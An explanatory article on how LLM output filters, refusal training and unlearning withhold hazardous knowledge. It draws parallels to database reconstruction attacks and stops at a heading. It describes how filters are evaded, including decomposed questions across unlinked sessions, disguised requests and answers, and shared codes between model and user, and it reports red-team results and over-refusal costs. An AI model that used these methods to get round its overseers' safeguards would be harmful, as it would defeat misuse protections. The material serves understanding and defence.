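# Output filters and hidden knowledge under repeated questioning

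## Two ways to withhold what a model knows

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal from their training text, including some information that their providers want no user to obtain. A provider can leave that knowledge in the model and block certain answers, or it can try to remove the knowledge. Research on database privacy, which predates these models, helps explain how blocking answers can fail.

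A payroll system might never state what any one employee earns but answer questions about groups. A colleague asks for the total salary of a department's eight people and gets 412,000, then asks for the total of the seven who joined before this year and gets 361,000. The one new hire therefore earns 51,000. The system broke none of its rules, since both answers concerned groups and neither contained the new hire's salary.

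A minimum group size would not have prevented the leak, because seven people count as a group just as eight do. Checking each answer more closely would not have helped either, because each is harmless on its own. Unless it blurred its totals, the system could have prevented the leak only by keeping a record of the first question and identifying that the second came from the same colleague, or from someone that colleague talks to. Larger departments are also at risk. Database researchers have proved that enough answers about groups, even slightly inexact ones, let a questioner rebuild most of a hidden record.

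A provider that filters a model's answers may be in the same position as the payroll system. That depends on how closely a language model resembles a database, and on whether removing the knowledge works any better than filtering the answers.

### Blocked answers and altered weights

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions of real text. Beam, a model that Reflection AI released for anyone to download, has 501.3 billion weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion words and word fragments, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Here, a model holds a fact if some method of questioning or inspection can recover it from the weights better than a guess would.

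A fact that a model has learned isn't stored in any particular weight. An administrator can delete one employee's row from a payroll database, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a single item in a trained model. Models also generalise, so they can produce things that no one put in directly. One of the paper's examples is an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

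In the narrow sense, an output filter is a separate program that inspects each of a model's answers and blocks or replaces it before the user sees it. Providers also train models to decline certain requests themselves. The two look much alike to the user, and the term can cover both when the difference does not matter. Beam is a current example of trained refusal. Its developers rewarded it for declining or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. In their tests it declined or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones, so it made mistakes in both directions.

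Unlearning and training-data filtering instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model's weights. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Training-data filtering, the approach of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removes the relevant documents before training. If either worked completely, a questioner who got past every refusal still couldn't get the knowledge from the model.

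A developer that says it has "removed" a topic may mean that the model no longer gives the answers, or that its weights no longer carry the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues call the first suppression and the second removal, and they observe that most of what researchers call unlearning in generative models is suppression. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", likewise objects to using it for methods that train a model to refuse, make particular phrases less likely, or filter inputs and outputs while the model runs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a step between suppression and removal, in which the knowledge inside the model has weakened but not disappeared.

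A model processes text through many layers, and a final stage converts the result into words. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows mathematically that this final stage can become insensitive to a topic while the earlier layers still encode it. The answers then look the same as if the model had lost the knowledge.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) offers an exact criterion, with a harmless example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which the right answer was 1949, and imagine training the same model there and then applying the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the resulting weights which world they came from. Write *Y* for the correct answer, θ for the weights after training and *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The condition is then

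*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that has merely learned not to mention the date fails this test.

Many researchers use a different standard, which is that the unlearned model should match one trained from scratch without the unwanted documents. A model can meet this standard and still know what was in those documents. Suppose a developer retrains a model without a leaked payroll file, but a press release that stays in the training data gives the chief executive's salary. The retrained model may still know the salary. That might be good enough for a deletion request under privacy law, but it isn't for hazardous knowledge, because the provider wants to remove the fact regardless of which document it came from.

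### Asking in pieces

Most people who learn something they were not meant to learn use more than one question. Suppose a genealogy service refuses to name Tom's father. A user asks who Tom's paternal grandmother is, and the service says she is Ruth. The user then asks for the names of Ruth's sons and learns that she had only one, Daniel, who must therefore be Tom's father.

This user is an adaptive questioner, someone who chooses each question in light of the answers and refusals received so far. Here, the second question depended on the first answer. The questions are also decomposed, meaning that each is permissible but their answers together bear on a forbidden one. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines this for harmful tasks with a set of conditions. The service refuses the task when someone asks for it outright, but would allow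 each of the smaller requests if it saw that request alone. The answers together are enough to complete the task, though no single one is. The questioner must also be unable to complete the task without the service, because otherwise the answers would have contributed nothing that mattered.

A stateless monitor judges only the current request or conversation, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier traffic. Papers define the two terms differently. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the stateless monitor receives only the latest message, and the stateful monitor receives everything up to that point. The stateful monitor did better on decomposed requests with all nine models that ran both versions. The gain ranged from 0.033 to 0.089 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless. The benchmark's data are synthetic, and the paper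 presents the result as a check that known effects reappear, not as a discovery.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, counts a monitor as stateful only if it can draw on other sessions and other accounts, so even one that reads a whole transcript is ordinary. The payroll case shows why this wider boundary is the important one. A monitor that read the colleague's whole conversation would see both totals only if the colleague asked for both in that conversation. To connect requests made in separate conversations, the provider needs linkage, meaning evidence that separate sessions or accounts belong to one party.

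### Forced answers and inferred ones

A filtered model can fail in two ways. A user can find wording that defeats the refusal and get a forbidden answer, which is usually called a jailbreak. A user can also work out the forbidden answer from answers the filter permits. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of user a security adversary and the second an inferential adversary.

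They also measure the two differently. For a jailbreak the score is one or zero: the output either belongs to a set of forbidden outputs or it does not. By that measure the payroll system did perfectly, twice. For inference the thing to measure is the questioner's belief. Let *p* be the probability that the questioner gave to the correct answer beforehand, and *p′* the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

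*p′* × log(*p′* / *p*).

Suppose the colleague knew only that the new hire's pay fell in one of four equally likely bands, so that *p* = 0.25. The first total reveals the department's average, which might raise the probability of the right band to 0.4. Using base-2 logarithms, the leakage so far is about 0.27 bits. After the second total the colleague is certain, so *p′* is 1 and the leakage is 2 bits. Without the factor *p′* in front, going from 0.1% to 0.9% confidence would count as much as going from 10% to 90%, although only the second change gives the questioner something to act on.

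Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks does little to prevent inference, because someone who infers a secret from permitted answers never needs the model to break a rule. In Glukhov and colleagues' tests on a filtered model, inference from permitted answers leaked more on average than a standard jailbreak did, though in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance. The parallel with databases concerns inference, in which the secret gets out even though the filter works as designed.

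### WMDP, and how much a score on it can establish

To compare filters with weight-level removal, researchers need to test whether a model holds hazardous knowledge, but they cannot safely publish that knowledge in an answer key. They usually substitute the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current version has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

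Specialists wrote questions that were close to the dangerous material but did not contain it. A question may cover a precursor of hazardous knowledge, a neighbouring topic, or one component of a larger whole. Any question that reviewers flagged as sensitive was removed. Similarly, a payroll office could test whether a clerk had been reading confidential files by asking about pay bands and bonus dates, but not about anyone's salary.

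To check whether WMDP is a good stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that WMDP tracks knowledge of more dangerous facts, at least in those two models, but it isn't evidence about what anyone could do with the facts. Li and colleagues note that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, but they do take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge.

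Whether that last inference holds depends on how the tester runs the test. Instead of having its models write an answer, Reflection AI took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D a model gave the highest probability, which leaves little room for a refusal. Despite its refusal training, Beam got 62.4% of the chemistry questions right this way, among open-weight models that scored from 58.6% to 78.2%. Guessing would give 25%. A later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports an evaluation that instructed the model to pick an option at random whenever a question looked hazardous. Accuracy fell, although the weights had not changed. A low score can therefore result from missing knowledge or from the model following an instruction to guess.

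A model can also score well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the material. *Deep Ignorance* gave three models the answer options from the biology section without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 items (31.81%), whereas independent guessing would have produced about 20 such items. Something in the options, such as their wording, was giving the answer away, and the paper now also reports results on the remaining 868 questions.

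Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory task. Half had help from Beam and half from the Chinese model Kimi K3. Seventeen of the twenty plans scored zero, although both models had scored about twice the reference figure for human experts on a separate test of practical laboratory knowledge in the same general field. The trial supports only limited conclusions because it had so few participants and no laboratory work, and one person using Kimi K3 did far better than everyone else. A plan may have scored zero because the novice failed to ask the right questions, or because the model knew the answer and declined to give it.

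## How a filter judges a single answer

A commercial model usually has several safeguards, and each one checks a different part of the exchange between user and model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published detailed accounts of its own safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Both versions are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This section instead uses the example of a payroll assistant that must not disclose anyone's pay.

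### One request, several checks

Suppose a user asks the assistant what the new hire earns. The request first goes to an input classifier, a separate language model that scores how likely it is that the user is asking for restricted material. The classifier can judge only the user's wording, because the assistant hasn't answered yet. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the request.

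Otherwise the main model processes the whole conversation and either declines, because of its refusal training, or writes a draft.

An output classifier scores the draft. Chat services display text while the model is still producing it, so this classifier can't wait for the finished answer. After every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates, from the text so far, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. A draft that begins "The new hire's annual salary is" should push the estimate up before any figure appears. When the estimate crosses the threshold the system stops the answer, but it can't take back words that the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier with a score that can rise but never fall:

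*s*ₜ = max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ),

where *p*ᵢ is the estimate after token *i*. Training on this maximum from the start could be unstable, so they began with the separate estimates and moved over to the maximum during the first three-quarters of training.

A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while holding extra refusals under fixed limits, such as 0.5% on a public collection of multi-turn conversations.

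Nothing in this sequence reads the user's other conversations, as a stateful monitor might.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

The "constitution" in the system's name is a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, is permitted. The list includes permitted content because a classifier trained only on prohibitions blocks too much.

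Sharma and colleagues used the list to generate training examples. They prompted a model that had no refusal training to write questions in every category, and then to write harmful and harmless answers to them. They translated and paraphrased the results and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless material collected from contractors. They then trained copies of Claude to distinguish harmful material from harmless. When the developers learn of a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

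The method does little against decomposed questions. Each label describes one exchange, so a question that is harmless alone is labeled "harmless", and the classifier learns to let it through.

### What the red-teamers achieved

Developers test filters by inviting people, known as red-teamers, to attack them. For the first system, Anthropic invited 405 people and told them how it worked. About 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of restricted questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who needs help with many steps can't rely on a trick that works only once.

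Participants sought answers to ten target questions. A grading model compared each answer with answers from an unguarded model, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), none of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five.

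Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and concluded that many of those answers were less useful than their scores suggested. The larger problem is that this system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which should make it harder to beat.

They then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and many more examples of permitted content. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the broader rules of the original trial, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. But the red-teamers had attacked only the earlier system, so the best evidence of robustness and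 usability came from different filters.

In a smaller comparison, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the red-teamers' prompts against several set-ups, and the separate classifiers provided nearly all the protection against these prompts. About 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training and 14% against a model with it. Adding the input classifier cut the figure to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

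Sharma and colleagues also estimated how such a filter affects a long task. If a questioner has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model as an illustration. Independence is its weakest assumption, because a questioner can reuse wording that worked at an earlier step and ask again after a failure.

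### Reading the question with the answer

If a user asks the payroll assistant "Does the new hire earn 51,000?", the answer "Yes" reveals the salary. A classifier that reads only answers can't distinguish this "Yes" from any other. The first system's input classifier might have blocked the question, but neither classifier scored the question and the answer together.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could use this gap by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked restricted by itself. The disguises also made the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

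The successor system uses an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. On its own, this classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by adding a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier could be allowed many false alarms because an alarm led only to a second check.

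In the final version a linear probe replaces the smaller classifier. As Claude processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of these and converts it into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* stands for the activations, training sets *w* and *b*, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe is almost free. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

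The probe was hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while an answer can be harmless for a hundred words and harmful afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores from the probe, so that it wasn't penalised for giving a harmless opening a low score. They also averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word would not block a good answer. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, and together they did better than either alone.

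Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with red-teamers, who this time had eight target questions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
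| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, and every query were an independent try, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in it. For the probe design, the same calculation gives about 15%. Anthropic also changed the bounties and the target questions between trials, which makes the rows harder to compare.

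Results also depend on the attacker. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new architecture. The 0.05% is also an average over all of Claude's traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with biology or chemistry. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers did.

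### Filters in use in late 2026

Biologists get refusals much more often than one time in two thousand. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 expert-written biology prompts. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% in October to 57% in early November, while most other models' scores barely moved. A filter's behaviour can evidently change after release, so measurements made at launch can go out of date.

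In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistaken refusals. Anthropic still barred some dual-use work, including virology and toxicology.

These filters hide knowledge that remains in the weights. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it gave a small group of vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks some safeguards. The two models score about the same except where Fable 5's classifiers trigger, and there Fable 5 scores about as well as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

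A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as capable of helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards as on Fable 5 and 5.1. For computer security, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on its classifiers' false alarms. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but the extra margin was probably causing legitimate security researchers' requests to be refused.

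In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six-week delay in Johnson's headline was a separate decision that postponed the initial training of Anthropic's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

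### What theory rules out

Better classifiers make fewer mistakes, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any filter could make none. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined filters that permit or forbid texts based on their meaning. Models can write computer programs, and the paper takes a program's meaning to be what it does. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can classify every possible program correctly by what it does.

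Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also allows a cautious filter that blocks any program it can't verify, though this would block many good programs too. The same theorem applies to antivirus software, which is still useful.

Their other theorem covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the user and the model may share a code unknown to the filter, that the model can apply any such code without error, and that a forbidden answer stays forbidden when encoded. For example, some code turns the forbidden sentence "The new hire earns 51,000" into the permitted sentence "The meeting is on Tuesday". A filter that reads only the output can't rule out that this code was used, so it has to forbid the sentence about the meeting as well. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the filter must permit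 everything or forbid everything.

Real models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, although Glukhov and colleagues expected that giving models tools to run programs would reduce these mistakes. The theorem also does not apply when a filter reads the user's request along with the answer, as an exchange classifier does.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that no efficient filter outside the model can be relied on to catch every harmful prompt, and it identifies similar barriers for filters on outputs. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are unproven conjectures that certain computations take too long to be feasible. Everyday encryption depends on similar conjectures.

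Cryptographers can lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. If the model can do that much computation and the filter can't, the filter can't tell whether the message is harmful. Filters nearly always use less computation than the models they guard, and Anthropic's work on its classifiers went largely into reducing that computation further.

The paper concludes that a model's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. The result applies to filters that use only the model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't cover the part of Anthropic's newer system that uses a probe to read the model's activations. It also doesn't establish how often a filter will fail. A good filter may stop nearly all the harmful prompts that people actually send, even if there are others that no filter can recognise.

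*LLM Censorship* also argues that decomposed questions, asked in separate conversations, can defeat even a filter that judges every exchange correctly. If *w* is the forbidden answer, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the permitted answers and *S* is the way they fit together, then

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ),

and the filter never encounters *w* at all. In the extreme case the filter permits only two answers, "yes" and "no". Each carries at most one bit, and 17 bits are enough to specify any whole-number salary below 131,072, so 17 answers could disclose it. A filter that also read the questions would have a chance to stop this.

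Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, and should both control who has access to what and monitor users. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to Mythos to vetted partners. A provider could instead approve every possible combination of questions and answers in advance, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table.

The argument requires the questioner to know *S*. Someone who spells out a secret by asking a model for one letter at a time learns nothing, because they must already know the secret to choose the letters. In other cases *S* is easy to find, as with the two payroll totals, where it was a subtraction.

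## How permitted answers can rebuild a hidden record

By the 1970s, database designers knew that a questioner could isolate one person by subtracting one total from another, as the colleague did in the payroll example. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about small groups protects almost nobody, though many still believed it made a system safe.

### Getting round a minimum group size

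The system they studied holds records on *n* people and answers questions about any group with at least *k* and at most *n* − *k* members. Without the upper limit, someone could find one person's value as the payroll colleague did, by subtracting the total for everyone else from the total for everyone.

In one example, a database holds records on 12 people at a university college and *k* = 2, so the system answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10. A questioner knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants to learn her salary. The system refuses to give a total for a group of one. But it reports that the five women in the college earn $90,000 in total and that the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. The group of four is called a tracker because it helps the questioner track down her salary.

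This tracker works only for Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found a kind that works for everyone in the database. It can be any group *T* with at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* members. Write *q*(*G*) for the total over a group *G*, and let *C* be a group too small to ask about. The questioner asks about *T* and about everyone outside *T*, and adds the answers to get *Q*, the total for the whole database. The next two questions are about *C* combined with *T*, and *C* combined with everyone outside *T*. Those two answers together count everyone once and the members of *C* a second time, so

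*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *Q*.

The seven men in the college can serve as *T*. The men earn a total of $104,000 and the women $90,000, so *Q* is $194,000. Dodd and the men together earn $119,000. Dodd and the women together earn $90,000, since she is one of them. These two totals add up to $209,000, which is $15,000 more than *Q*, and that difference is Dodd's salary. The questioner can use the same seven men to find anyone else's salary.

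Raising the minimum group size, *k*, doesn't help much. No general tracker can exist once *k* exceeds *n*/4, but Denning and colleagues describe a pair of groups that can serve the same purpose for *k* up to *n*/3. When *k* is *n*/3, the system is already refusing questions about two-thirds of all possible group sizes.

Trackers are also easy to find. When *n* is at least 4*k*, a general tracker must exist if the records fall into 2*k* + 1 or more distinguishable classes. Real records vary a great deal, and that variety is also what makes a database useful. In one medical database, ten characteristics distinguished 98% of the records. If every value of each characteristic is equally common, more than 99% of possible groups will often work as trackers, so a questioner can guess one.

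Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't offer both complete secrecy and exact statistics about arbitrary groups. One option they listed was to give up exactness, for example by adding random errors to the answers.

### Three secret bits

Subtracting one total from another is a special case of a more general method, in which the questioner looks for records that fit all the answers at once. Suppose a company records whether each of three employees received a bonus, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. It never discloses one person's bit, but it will say how many people in any pair received a bonus. Its answers are

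*b*₁ + *b*₂ = 1,  *b*₁ + *b*₃ = 2,  *b*₂ + *b*₃ = 1.

The second answer means that the first and third employees both received bonuses. The first answer then means that the second employee did not, so the bits are 1, 0, 1. All the questions were about groups of the same size, and no group contained another.

The three answers would have revealed the bits whatever their values, because adding the first two sums and subtracting the third always leaves twice *b*₁. The same calculation would work for salaries.

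The questioner can also think of this as elimination, since only one of the eight possible lists of three bits fits the answers. If the company's counts could each be wrong by one, the same three answers would fit six of the eight lists and the questioner would have learned very little, so a small amount of inaccuracy is good protection when there are only three people.

The questioner doesn't have to choose the questions, either. *Reconstruction Attacks* (Wu, 2021) gives an example using a published table like those a census office produces. The table shows that an area has three male residents, with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. Assuming only that each is between 1 and 125 years old, there are more than 300,000 possible combinations of ages. The table reduces these to 30. One resident must be 30, and the ages of the other two must add up to 102.

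### Inexact answers to every question

Inaccurate answers protect people less well in larger databases than the three-person example suggests. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003, in two theorems that shaped later research on database privacy. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook sums up the lesson as the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery": "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions ..." (quoted in Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020, *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*).

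In the model that Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues use to explain the theorems, a database holds records on *n* people, each with one secret bit. The questioner knows some other details about each person, such as name, age or start date, but not the secret bit. For each question, the questioner uses the known details to pick out a group and asks how many of its members have a secret bit of 1. Each answer may be off by up to α*n*, where α is a fraction such as 0.05. It makes no difference whether the errors are random or designed to mislead.

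For the first theorem, the questioner asks about every possible group. There are 2ⁿ groups, because each person can be in or out. The questioner then searches all possible lists of secret bits and picks any that agrees with every answer to within α*n*. At least one exists, because the true list qualifies. By the theorem, the chosen list is wrong about at most 4α*n* people.

The proof starts with the people whose true bit is 1 but whom the chosen list marks 0. One of the questions was about exactly this group. Its true count is the number of people in it, while its count according to the chosen list is zero. The system's answer was within α*n* of the true count, and also within α*n* of zero, because the questioner picked a list that fits every answer. The group therefore has at most 2α*n* members. The same reasoning applies to the people whom the list wrongly marks 1, whose true count is zero,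 so the list is wrong about at most 4α*n* people in total.

The questioner never has to work out who is in these groups, because the questioner has asked about every group, including those two.

With *n* = 100 and α = 0.05, each answer can be off by as much as 5, and the chosen list is wrong about at most 20 people. Random guessing would be wrong about 50 people on average. An error of 5 makes a question about any one person useless, since the true answer is either 0 or 1. The questioner gets the information by finding a single list that fits all the answers.

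The argument extends from bits to numbers. If a payroll system covers 100 employees and gives every total to within 5,000, the errors in the questioner's list of salaries add up to at most 20,000, so at most 20 salaries can be wrong by 1,000 or more.

The theorem holds for every list of secrets, including one produced by tossing coins, so the attack doesn't depend on patterns in the population. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reconstruction from ordinary statistical inference for this reason. A study might find that long-serving staff usually receive bonuses, which suggests something about any long-serving employee. But the study would have found the same thing without that employee's record, whereas reconstruction recovers facts that only the record could have supplied.

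Dwork and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a blurred version of a database cannot be both safe to publish and accurate for every possible question, because that much accuracy allows reconstruction. Statisticians had hoped to publish such a version so that it could answer questions nobody had thought of yet. Instead, whoever holds the data has to decide which questions deserve accurate answers.

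### Fewer questions and smaller errors

Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰ questions, a number with 31 digits. The second theorem needs far fewer, but it also needs more accurate answers.

This time the questioner picks each group at random, as if tossing a coin for each person, and asks only O(*n*) questions, a number that grows in proportion to *n*. To avoid searching through every list of zeros and ones, the questioner lets each bit be any number between 0 and 1. The questioner then uses linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, to find numbers that fit all the answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1. With high probability, the result is wrong about at most O(α²*n*²) people.

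Let *E* = α*n* be the largest error in any answer. The number of wrong bits is then at most a constant multiple of *E*². This bound is a small fraction of *n* only when *E* is well below √*n*.

The square root arises because mistakes partly cancel in a random group. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about *m* people. A random group contains about half of them, and the people wrongly marked 1 partly offset the people wrongly marked 0. The candidate's count for the group will still typically differ from the true count by an amount on the order of √*m*. If that is more than the system's errors could explain, the answer eliminates the candidate. Repeated questions therefore soon eliminate lists for which *m* is much larger than *E*².

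Wu gives explicit numbers for a version that uses random questions but keeps the exhaustive search. Each random question has at least a one-in-ten chance of eliminating a list that is wrong about at least 256*E*² people, so the chance that such a list survives 20*n* questions is less than one in 2²ⁿ. Since there are only 2ⁿ lists, any such list is extremely unlikely to survive.

For a database of a million people with answers accurate to within 10, this guarantees at most 25,600 wrong bits, or about 2.6%, after 20 million questions. If the answers are only accurate to within 100, the bound is 2.56 million wrong bits, which is more than the whole database and so guarantees nothing. Wu notes that the figure of 256 could be lowered, so real attacks may do better than these bounds.

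Dwork and Yekhanin (2008) strengthened the attack in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*. They reduced the number of questions to exactly *n*, all fixed in advance, and removed the small chance of failure. They point out that in every attack of this type in the literature, the questioner asks all the questions before analysing the answers. A system therefore can't rely on spotting someone who changes their questions in response to its answers.

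Occasional wild errors don't protect the data either. According to Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, a questioner can reconstruct the data efficiently if about three-quarters of the answers have small errors and the rest are arbitrary. With unlimited computing time, it is enough for 51% of the answers to have small errors. The share must be above half because, as Dwork and Yekhanin describe, a system could answer half of the questions from the true list and half from its exact opposite, and the questioner couldn't tell which was which.

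### Stopping reconstruction without protecting privacy

The payroll system could prevent reconstruction by secretly picking half of the employees at random, answering every question from their records alone, and doubling the counts. Its answers would usually be off by roughly √*n*, or somewhat more if it had to answer a very large number of questions. It could answer an enormous number of them to within 5%. But the answers would contain no information about the employees it left out, so a questioner could only guess their bits. Even someone who learned everything about the sampled half would get only about 75% of the full list right.

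The first theorem still holds, because it applies only when the system gives a good answer about every group. This system would report zero if the questioner asked about exactly the employees it left out.

Sampling does not protect the people in the sample, because the answers may reveal their secrets completely. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues use this example to show that a system can block reconstruction without preserving privacy. Other attacks establish only whether a particular person's record is in the database, and some succeed even when the errors are much larger than √*n*. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if the database covers patients at one clinic. Dwork and colleagues report that the US National Institutes of Health changed its rules on access to summary statistics from genetic studies after researchers used such statistics to carry out a membership attack.

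Reconstruction is harder with some types of question. The attack works when the groups overlap in many different ways, as random groups do. Groups defined by combinations of ordinary characteristics, such as people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can also be varied enough. In a histogram, such as a payroll system's count of employees in each of ten pay bands, every employee appears in just one count, so the questioner has no overlapping counts to use to cancel the errors. Threshold questions, such as how many people earn less than 30,000 or less than 40,000, are also less useful to the questioner, because each group contains the one before it.

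For both of these, a system can keep errors well below √*n* while providing differential privacy, a guarantee that the answers hardly change when one person's record is added or removed. A system that allows only a narrow range of questions can therefore be both more accurate and safer than one that allows any question.

### Diffix

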